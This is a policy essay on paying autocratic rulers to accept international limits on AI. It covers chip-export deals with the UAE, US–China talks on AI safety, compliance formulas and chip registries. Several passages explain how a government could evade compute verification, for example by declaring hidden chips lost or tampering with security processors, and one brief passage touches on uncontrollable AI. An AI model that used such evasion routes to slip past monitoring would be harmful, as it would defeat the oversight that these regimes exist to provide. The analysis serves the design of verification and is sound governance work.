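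Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. It proposes a group of countries that would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that might otherwise miss out, and working together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules, partly by controlling chip exports. The United States and its allies would lead the group because they dominate the supply of advanced chips. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on the strategic use of such benefits, quotes O'Keefe's aim that they should "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". This is close to a minimum price, except that O'Keefe means burdens on the country, while the minimum price covers only those on the ruler's supporters.

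Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Training above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. This makes it harder to calculate how much to pay a ruler to join, because he gives up little if the institutes never order a pause and a great deal if they do. Suppose a pause would cost his supporters $1 billion a year and he thinks there is a 20 percent chance of one. He might sign for $200 million a year, but once the institutes order the pause, he needs the full $1 billion a year to obey it.

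In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed pairing membership with trade restrictions. An international organisation would certify whether each country enforced minimum standards for AI. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. The benefit of joining is therefore access to markets that outsiders lose, much as with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

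*Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the fullest list of what the United States could offer, including aid, electricity grids, monitored access to private AI models, military protection, defences against biological weapons and a part in decisions about how to test or use new systems. The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. It suggests that China might need a share of power before it gave up developing very advanced AI. If China received only benefits, the United States could break its promises and keep sole control of the technology, leaving China with little in return.

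| Proposal | Who would benefit | Form of payment | In return for | Is the payment different for autocracies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and others | Mostly countries that would otherwise miss out | Resources for building AI, access to AI systems, or money | Sometimes cooperation on AI governance, sometimes nothing | No |
| *Chips for Peace* | Members, especially those with little AI of their own | Benefits of AI | Regulating AI and helping to stop its spread | No, though American allies would lead |
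| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | All parties, through greater safety | No fixed payment; incentives are one part of the design | Audits, and pauses if necessary | No |
| Trager and others | Countries with a certificate | Access to markets and chips | Enforcing minimum standards | No |
| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Allies and rivals of the United States | Money, AI access, protection, a part in decisions | Safe development, or giving up some development | No, but it treats allies and rivals differently |

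None of these proposals adjusts the payment to how a country chooses its ruler, which selectorate theory suggests could waste a lot of money. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, for example, mentions paying aid directly to the citizens of other countries. In the earlier example of a country of 20 million people, an agreement would cost each of the ruler's 1,000 supporters $20,000 a year. Giving $10 to every citizen would cost the payer $200 million, but the supporters would get only $10,000 in total and lose $20 million, so the ruler would still refuse to sign. Giving $20 million to the supporters alone would be enough to change his mind. Making both payments, for a total of $220 million, would compensate the supporters and leave the citizens better off too.

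The same essay briefly suggests diplomatic assurances about the treatment of particular people, such as another country's party leaders. Such an assurance is a purely private good. It could matter more to a ruler than a new power grid and would cost almost no money, but many voters would object to protecting him from justice.

### G42's break with China

The closest anyone has come to a bargain with an autocracy over AI involves G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother, so the ruling family directly loses from a concession and gains from a payment.

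American officials feared G42 would let technology leak to China, because it used equipment from Huawei and held shares in other Chinese firms. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later he said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Press reports said Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by Tahnoon, had taken over managing that fund, so some of the separation may have been only formal. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security.

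The chips came slowly. Microsoft said that by the end of the Biden administration it had licences to install the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. In May 2025 the Trump administration reportedly reached a preliminary agreement to let the country import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, and the same number to the Saudi company Humain. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of what the preliminary agreement would have given it in one year.

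The terms became much more generous in July 2026. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that G42 can buy the most advanced processors without limit but must become an American company within nine months. That would replace a promise to favour the United States with a change of ownership, which is harder to reverse.

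These are permissions, and the chips are of no use until there is a data centre with the electricity to run them. G42's main project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres on a planned five-gigawatt campus. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts, roughly enough to run 100,000 chips, were still due to start operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). So G42 made its concession almost three years before the largest part of the reward was ready. That delay would roughly halve the reward's value to a ruler with a δ of 0.8.

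The UAE was paid to side with the United States and protect American technology. The deal did not limit what G42 could train or let outsiders judge whether its models were dangerous. G42 and the Chinese company Zhipu AI were among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises, in May 2024. Nobody paid either company to sign, as the pricing rule predicts for a promise that is easy to make and that no outsider enforces.

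It is also hard to say what the United States received in return for the later approvals. The Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, including during the war that began in February 2026, its trade, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the chips as a reward for military help. A payer therefore cannot infer from these approvals how many chips it takes to get a state to cut ties with China, because the same chips also rewarded help in a war.

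The rule also promised favourable treatment for MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The order of events does not prove that one deal was a reward for the other, but a leader who gains privately from an agreement has less reason to ask whether the concession is worth it. A payer would need rules against such conflicts of interest, as well as checks on where the ruler's money goes.

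The United States gave up a useful form of control when it dropped the licences. While each large shipment needed approval, the chips arrived in instalments, and an official could stop the next one simply by not approving it. To stop a shipment now, the government would have to change a published rule over the objections of American companies with contracts in the UAE. G42's deadline for becoming American gives the United States some leverage until about April 2027, but after that the arrangement will look much more like a payment in full.

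Other Gulf states are making similar deals. Qatar may import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the Qatari company Qai and 200,000 for data centres run by American companies, according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026). These states also depend heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how a crisis at the top of the company in November 2026 could complicate the Gulf's plans. A government that accepts payment in chips therefore risks problems at the chipmaker as well as the payer changing her mind.

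### The talks between the United States and China

In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China discussed AI safety directly, with no side payment on offer. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments warn each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and on the machines that make them. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), China had wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue.

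President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kinds of incident would count or what each side would tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

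On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

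Three days before Trump and Xi met again, the United States tightened its chip controls. It already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop this. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 760 H100 chips, which would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

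The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the result differ. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. The Chinese state news agency's account (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*) is vaguer. In it, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump asked for more cooperation on superintelligence. It does not mention a military agreement, chips, or the agreement on minimum guardrails reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

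Trump and Xi appear to have endorsed human control in general terms. Disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On the same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

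The talks fit the pricing rule but are a weak test of it. A hotline, an exchange of testing methods and a statement of principle required almost no sacrifice from either leader's supporters, so neither side needed payment. A limit on training would require a larger sacrifice and therefore payment, but the United States excluded chips, the most obvious thing it could offer, from the talks. Drezner's work on inducements would predict this exclusion, since American officials expect many more disputes with China.

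When Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 chip to China, he asked for 25 percent of the revenue but no safety commitment. Having given that permission for money, the United States can no longer offer it in exchange for something else. New restrictions give the United States something it could later relax in exchange for a concession. But they also give China more reason to make its own chips, and American permission becomes less valuable as those chips improve.

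### Chips add to the capability the agreement limits

The most obvious objection to paying with chips is that they are what a country needs to break a limit on training. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025 could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days, if each performed about 10^15 useful operations a second. Civilian nuclear help raised the same worry, but a power reactor is awkward to turn into a weapons plant. Many of the chips that run models for customers can also train a new model, and an operator can switch them over without changing the building.

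One reply is that the payer can provide access instead of hardware. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes several ways to do this. The payer could let the ruler's companies use a finished model over the internet, which would let the payer filter its answers, watch for misuse and cut off access at any time. The payer could also offer a model one to three generations behind the best, or one built for a single purpose such as health care. Another option is to rent out computing power that customers can use only to run existing models. Future chips might contain mechanisms that allow training only below a certain limit.

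Remote access is safer only if the payer controls what the customer does with it, so these options are very different from renting out chips with no conditions. A company that rents 10,000 chips in another country can train the same model as one that owns them, which is why the American rule of November 2026 covers remote access. Critics of the UAE deal had already warned that computing power there could end up being rented to Beijing.

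Remote access is also worth less to the ruler, because it is harder to share among his supporters than ownership of a data centre, and the payer can withdraw it. In the earlier example, owning the chips brought his companies $1.5 billion a year and the minimum price was $1.1 billion. If remote access is worth only $900 million a year to them, the payer has to add another $200 million. The ruler may also worry that the payer will read his officials' questions to the model, or switch it off during a dispute.

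The Gulf deals are a compromise between the two approaches. American companies would run about four fifths of the chips in the preliminary UAE agreement and two thirds of those in the Qatari one. Local firms and the ruling families still profit from land, electricity and partnerships, but the companies that control most of the chips have to obey American law. A safety agreement could use the same arrangement and add inspections. It would also need rules for the American companies, because a model is just as dangerous if an American company trains it.

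### The last country to join

If an agreement works only when every country joins, the last ruler to sign can demand far more than his minimum price. Suppose the agreement is worth $100 billion to a payer if all ten countries join and nothing if any stays out, and each ruler would join for as little as $1 billion. Once nine have signed, the tenth can demand almost $100 billion, because the payer has already paid the other nine and will lose the whole benefit without him. All ten rulers can foresee this, so each has a reason to wait.

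The payer can hold back all the money until everyone has signed, but this helps only a little. She would then compare the final demand with a gain of $91 billion instead of $100 billion, so the last ruler could still ask for most of the gain. A better defence is to design an agreement that would work without him. Few countries can train the most advanced models or make the chips for them, so an agreement among those countries and the main hosts of data centres would provide most of the safety. A small state outside it would have little to withhold. However, as other countries joined, that state might become more attractive as a haven, and a developer would then offer its ruler more.

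Trade restrictions on outsiders can offset this. If staying out costs each of the ruler's supporters e dollars, his minimum price falls to W × (s − e). For example, if joining costs each of 1,000 supporters $20,000 and staying out costs each $25,000, the ruler does better to join even without payment. But the restrictions have to hurt his supporters. A chip ban that costs the country $3 billion but costs his supporters only $5 million lowers his price by $5 million, and it raises his price if some of them make money from smuggling.

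The November rule contains a version of this threat. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. The United States could attach similar penalties to a safety agreement, but so far it has used them to protect its lead over China.

Neither defence works well against a leading developer. An agreement without China would leave out one of the countries that matter most, and a chip ban hurts China less as it learns to make its own chips. The defences also work poorly against the United States. *Chips for Peace* and *Sharing the AI Windfall* describe it as the leader that other countries need to join, but a US government that rejects global rules may itself be the last holdout. Other countries have little to offer it in return for joining, except perhaps limits on their own AI development.

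### Payments that strengthen repression

AI access can also help a ruler control his population, which makes it more troubling than most forms of payment. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led local governments in China to buy more facial recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The technology's makers also became more innovative, so repression and technical progress supported each other.

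In selectorate theory, such technology could do lasting harm even if the ruler never used it against a protest. A ruler who replaces informers and police officers with cameras and software may need fewer people to stay in power. If W falls from 1,000 to 500, his next concession is cheaper to buy, and his supporters have even less reason to prefer public goods. AI could also give him income that depends less on the population's work, much as oil and political loans do. A payer who wants to leave citizens no worse off would have to take these effects into account.

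She could reduce the danger by excluding the police and intelligence services from access, or by offering models that can do only useful tasks, such as diagnosing disease. Monitoring access would help her enforce these conditions, which a ruler who owned the chips could ignore. Many autocracies can already buy surveillance systems from China, so an American model might add little to what their police can do.

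But a ruler will notice what the conditions take away. If AI appeals to him mainly because it makes his rule safer, a medical model is a poor substitute, and he will want something else to make up the difference. The payer then has to choose between spending more money and giving him the technology he wants. That choice is especially difficult in the Gulf, where money has little effect.

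## Whether a paid AI agreement would hold

A ruler who signs an AI agreement can take the payment and still train a forbidden model in secret. The earlier compliance condition doesn't account for the chance that a secret project gives the ruler an advantage no later punishment can remove, such as a lasting military lead.

### Adding a prize to the compliance condition

Suppose that when the detection lag ends, a cheating ruler has probability π (pi) of having won a prize worth G dollars to him. Complying is still worth (a − c)/(1 − δ), where a is the yearly payment and c the yearly cost of the concession. Cheating is worth the payments he collects before the payer catches him, plus the discounted chance of the prize:

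a(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L × πG

He complies if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

a ≥ c/δ^L + (1 − δ)πG

If a concession costs the ruler $50 million a year, δ is 0.8 and the lag is one year, the payer has to offer $62.5 million a year when there is no prize. If cheating has a 1 percent chance of winning a prize worth $1 trillion, the payer has to offer about $2.06 billion a year. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows what an AI lead would be worth to a ruler or how likely a secret project would be to win one.

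| Chance of winning the prize (π) | 3-month lag | 1-year lag | 3-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $53 million | $62.5 million | $98 million |
| 0.1 percent | $253 million | $263 million | $298 million |
| 1 percent | $2.05 billion | $2.06 billion | $2.10 billion |
| 5 percent | $10.05 billion | $10.06 billion | $10.10 billion |

Slow detection matters even though the payment changes little along each row, because a project that runs for longer has a better chance of succeeding. If the chance is 0.1 percent after three months, 1 percent after a year and 5 percent after three years, the required payment rises from $253 million to $2.06 billion and then to $10.1 billion. Cutting the detection lag from a year to three months would save the payer about $1.8 billion a year, enough to hire many inspectors.

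Patience also helps less than it did before. If the prize is a lead that brings in $200 billion a year forever, a ruler with a δ of 0.8 values it at $1 trillion and one with a δ of 0.9 at $2 trillion. The more patient ruler cares more about both losing his payments and winning the prize, so both rulers need about $2 billion a year on top of the ordinary payment.

Penalties would have to be enormous. The payer can punish the ruler only if he fails to win, since she may be unable to punish a ruler with a decisive lead. To offset a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion, she would have to be able to impose a loss of about $10.1 billion on him. The $100 million freeze in the earlier example, which cut the yearly payment by $20 million, would have little effect.

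For most autocracies π is practically zero, because they have neither the chips nor the engineers to win a race for advanced AI, so the ordinary condition still applies to them. In a country that could win, an honest ruler would receive $2 billion a year for a concession that costs him $50 million, and the payer's voters would have to accept this for as long as the agreement lasted.

### Finding hidden chips

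The best way to shorten the lag is to know where the chips are. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, so they set the limits low. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take 18 days to reach the monitored level and about five years to reach the banned level.

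Governments would look for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence. They could also demand to inspect a suspicious building. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them and a registry could record each one from the factory onwards. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check how they were being used.

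The obvious way for a ruler to get around a chip registry is to claim that some of his chips have gone missing. If a country has a million registered chips and reports 1 percent of them lost or broken, those 10,000 chips could be running in a secret building. If they were H100s, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in three days.

Hardware could make this excuse less useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed design in which a small security processor sits with each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. It could also require an operating licence, a digital permission that someone has to renew. If the licences lapsed, any chips that a government had hidden and reported as lost would stop working, and a government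 that had really lost its chips would be no worse off.

Rival countries would have to trust the design. They could develop it together, or each could supply its own security processor and have the chip shut down if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they checked one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, and a 95 percent chance if there were 3,000, assuming that they recognised the tampering. This is fairly reassuring for secret training projects, which need thousands of chips, but less so for the theft of a finished model, where one compromised device may be enough.

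None of this would cover the powerful chips that countries already own, which would still need inspection. No one has shown that such devices could withstand a government with years to attack them.

Inspectors may also learn things that they cannot tell the payer. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the American company Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A Chinese company would have even more reason to hide such details from American inspectors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and a payer might have to accept inspectors' conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

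False alarms also raise the required payment, because a ruler gains less from complying if he might lose his payments anyway. In the example with a 1 percent chance of the prize and a one-year lag, a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest ruler and permanently stopping his payments raises the required payment from $2.06 billion to about $2.6 billion. Inspectors who can tell a broken chip from a hidden one therefore save the payer money even when the ruler complies.

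### Verifying how chips are used or building in the rules

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that could use this hardware. In a verification-based agreement, each government proves that it is keeping to the rules, but it can still use its chips to break them. Other governments respond to a breach by means other than the hardware, probably including leaving the agreement. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training above a limit without passing safety checks. Governments can change the rules only if all or most of the participants sign the update with their digital keys.

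The ruleset looks safer, because a ruler who changes his mind would have to build unrestricted chips before his engineers could start training. That takes time, and others might notice. The ruleset could also reassure a ruler who distrusts the payer, since the payer's chips would be under the same rules, which her successor could not cancel alone.

The advantage may reverse once someone has cheated. Under a verification-based agreement, the other side still has unrestricted chips, so it can resume training as soon as it discovers the breach, which keeps the cheater's lead small. Under a ruleset, a government that secretly gets around the restrictions can use its chips freely while its rivals' chips stay locked. It could also refuse to sign any change that would unlock them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, as long as it dealt with the danger that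 led to the agreement.

The compliance condition leads to the same worry, because the payment needed can rise without the payer knowing. Under a ruleset, a ruler who cannot get around the restrictions has almost no chance of winning the prize, so a small payment is enough. If his engineers then find a flaw that gives him an even chance of winning $1 trillion, the payment needed to stop him using it jumps to $100 billion a year.

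Verification carries a different danger if the agreement collapses, because both sides would then have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could start a sudden race, using methods they had agreed were too dangerous. The prospect of such a race may deter cheating, but if deterrence fails, the race would make the collapse worse.

A mixed agreement could build a few simple rules into chips and leave the rest to inspectors. Writing a program that recognises every dangerous computation is hard, because the danger often comes from what people do with the result. A chip could more easily limit the size of a training run and report test results for models below that limit.

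Operating licences would also help a payer who pays in chips. She cannot withhold ordinary chips once she has delivered them, but a chip that needs a new licence every few months works like a payment in instalments. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. This protects the ruler, but one friendly government could keep his chips running even if he broke the agreement.

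### How an agreement ends

The payer and the ruler both need to know how long the restrictions will last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. These treaties mainly dealt with governments that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

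Finke considers a limit on training compute signed by China and NATO members. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and that neither can shut down the other's chips, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

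A government could also withdraw after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months, so the signatories would have some time to respond. Four months is short notice by diplomatic standards. The 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years.

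A fixed term brings back the problem of the last step. If nobody expects a renewal and cheating takes a year to detect, no ordinary yearly payment will stop the ruler from cheating in the final year. The payer could put a deposit in escrow until inspectors had checked that year, but if cheating gave the ruler a 1 percent chance of the $1 trillion prize, the deposit would have to be about $10 billion. Finke raises the related problem that developers who expect the limit to lapse will spend the final months preparing to expand.

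The payer also has to decide what to do when a ruler gives notice of withdrawal. If the payments stop at once, rulers have a reason to leave in secret instead. The payer may do better to keep paying until the four-month notice period ends, on condition that the inspectors stay.

### The pace of AI against the time to respond

Finke's seven-month lead comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one index. In its data, which run from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent reports disagree. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. The following month, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported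 that export controls and other pressures could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Both may be right, because a gap in test scores does not convert easily into months.

A seven-month lead could disappear before governments catch a cheater and respond. Suppose inspectors need three months to find a secret project, governments need two months to agree on a response, and the leading country needs four months to build new data centres. The response takes nine months, by which time a follower that started seven months behind could have passed a leader that stood still. If the leader still has unrestricted chips and can resume training at once, the response takes five months and the leader keeps some of its lead.

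AI models now improve a great deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study published in November, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete in half of their attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would make it grow about tenfold in a year. Detection that took about five years, as it did with CFC-11 and North Korea's uranium, would be far too slow for an agreement on AI.

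AI progress may speed up further. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. A secret project that used AI to do its research would also need fewer people, so it would have fewer potential informants.

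These measurements probably overstate how fast models become useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times longer than models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times longer than they could handle at Google. The growth rate seems more certain than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

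A hidden project would also advance more slowly than companies working openly, because it would have fewer chips and no customers to learn from. But it could start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and use its hidden chips to improve it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

A reasonable aim would be to detect a large secret project within a few months and to agree on the response in advance. Detection that fast looks possible at a registered data centre with inspectors inside, but much less certain for chips that have gone missing.

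### A ruler who needs fewer people

If AI does a ruler's policing and lets him stay in power with fewer supporters, it also changes how much he would charge to keep an agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that such uses of AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power, but do not discuss winning coalitions.

The ruler in the earlier example had a budget of $100 million, 1,000 supporters and a selectorate of 2,000. He paid his supporters about $33 million a year and kept $67 million. If AI did enough of the policing that he needed only 500 supporters, and an AI business added $50 million a year to his budget, then by the same formula he would pay the 500 supporters $37.5 million in total and keep $112.5 million.

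Compensating his supporters for an ordinary concession that costs each of them $20,000 now takes $10 million instead of $20 million. But to give up the AI, the ruler would have to win back 500 people he had dropped, some of whom might hold a grudge, and he would keep about $46 million less each year. The W × s pricing rule omits this loss because it counts only what supporters lose. A payer who used the rule to price a ban on his AI systems would therefore offer far too little.

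Most of the $46 million comes from the lost revenue. Without the AI business, halving the coalition would save the ruler only about $8 million a year. If his selectorate were a million instead of 2,000, it would save him about $8,000, because his supporters would already be easy to replace and would accept low pay. Automated policing may therefore save a ruler with a large selectorate little money, though he may value the extra security more.

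Some agreements cost less when the ruler is more secure. If AI raises his chance of surviving each year from 90 to 95 percent, his δ rises from 0.8 to about 0.844. The payment needed for a $50 million concession with a three-year detection lag and no prize then falls from $98 million to roughly $83 million.

AI could also enlarge the winning coalition. A ruler who replaces police officers with software depends on the engineers who maintain it and the officials who hold the passwords. If they are hard to replace, they can demand as much as a general with loyal troops. No study has yet measured whether AI makes winning coalitions smaller. Evidence from China that facial recognition reduces protests shows that it can help control people outside the coalition, but not that it makes the people inside unnecessary.

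A payer can avoid some of this difficulty by letting rulers keep using existing AI. The proposal by Scher and colleagues restricts new training but allows continued use of current models. A ruler who needs AI mainly to watch his population could sign such an agreement and continue the surveillance. The agreement would therefore cost the payer less, but it would not help the ruler's citizens.

### A ruler who fears losing control of AI

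Fear can do some of the work of payment. A secret project might produce a system that its makers cannot control, and a ruler who believes this has less reason to cheat. If he thinks that cheating has a probability κ (kappa) of causing a disaster that would cost him D dollars, the condition becomes:

a ≥ c/δ^L + (1 − δ)(πG − κD)

If a ruler with a 1 percent chance of winning $1 trillion also has a 0.5 percent chance of losing that amount, the payment for a one-year lag falls from $2.06 billion to $1.06 billion. If the two chances are equal, it falls to $62.5 million. The payment cannot fall below c unless the ruler is frightened enough to want the limits even if unpaid.

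Aarne and Petrie use a similar idea to ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement without payment. They give the agreement a value of 1 and winning the race a value of U. Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth nothing. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first side to cheat would otherwise win, the agreement holds when:

U × (1 − d) × p < 1

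If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, neither side gains by cheating unless it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, that threshold falls to 56 percent. Increasing the chance of catastrophe to about one in three would then raise it to 75 percent.

The same calculation shows when a leading country would need to be paid to join. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, with U at 1.5 and d at 10 percent. Racing is then worth 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that the country behind could offer concessions to make up the difference. Here, the concessions would have to make the agreement 8 percent more valuable to the leader. In that case, China might have to pay a reluctant United States to join.

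The result depends heavily on the assumption that losing the race is no better than catastrophe. Suppose losing is worth 0.3 instead of zero, and a government has a 70 percent chance of winning if it cheats. Racing is then worth about 1.03 instead of 0.95, which is enough to make the government cheat rather than comply. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI.

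A ruler's fears are also hard to know. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome from AI as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. But a ruler may hear mostly from officials who want a bigger AI programme. Public statements are a poor guide, since a ruler can call for human control of AI, as Xi has done, without giving anything up. A frightened ruler who expects payment also has a reason to hide that fear.

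The payer might reduce the danger and learn about the ruler's concerns by working with him on AI safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research that rivals could share without giving away secrets or making each other's AI more powerful. They found verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable. One precedent they cite is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Similar safeguards for AI would make a good payment, because they would protect the ruler from his own subordinates and be of little use for breaking the agreement.

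A ruler may also break an agreement out of fear. If he suspects that the payer is training forbidden models, he may decide that keeping the agreement is riskier than breaking it. He would need to be able to inspect the payer's data centres too, and payment would not replace those inspections.

### Which promises payment could sustain

Payment works best where a secret breach brings little advantage or inspectors would find it quickly.

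| Commitment | Could secret cheating win a lasting advantage? | How soon would others notice? | What could payment do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents | Hardly ever | Perhaps years, unless the harm crosses a border | Probably sustain it |
| Hosting only inspected data centres | Unlikely while inspectors are present | Days to months | Sustain it if it beats offers from developers |
| Keeping chips from smugglers | Rarely, for one small shipment | At the next count | Help, together with penalties |
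| Limiting training in a leading country | Yes | Months, or longer if chips are hidden | Cover remaining losses after both sides accept limits |
| Limiting research on algorithms | Yes | Possibly never | Very little |

Incident reporting is cheap to pay for, even though a ruler can hide an incident for a long time. If reporting costs his supporters $500,000 a year and concealment takes three years to detect, the required payment is just under $1 million. Paying for each report would give the ruler a reason to want more incidents, as the HFC-23 credits did with the gas they covered, so the payer should pay for a working reporting system instead.

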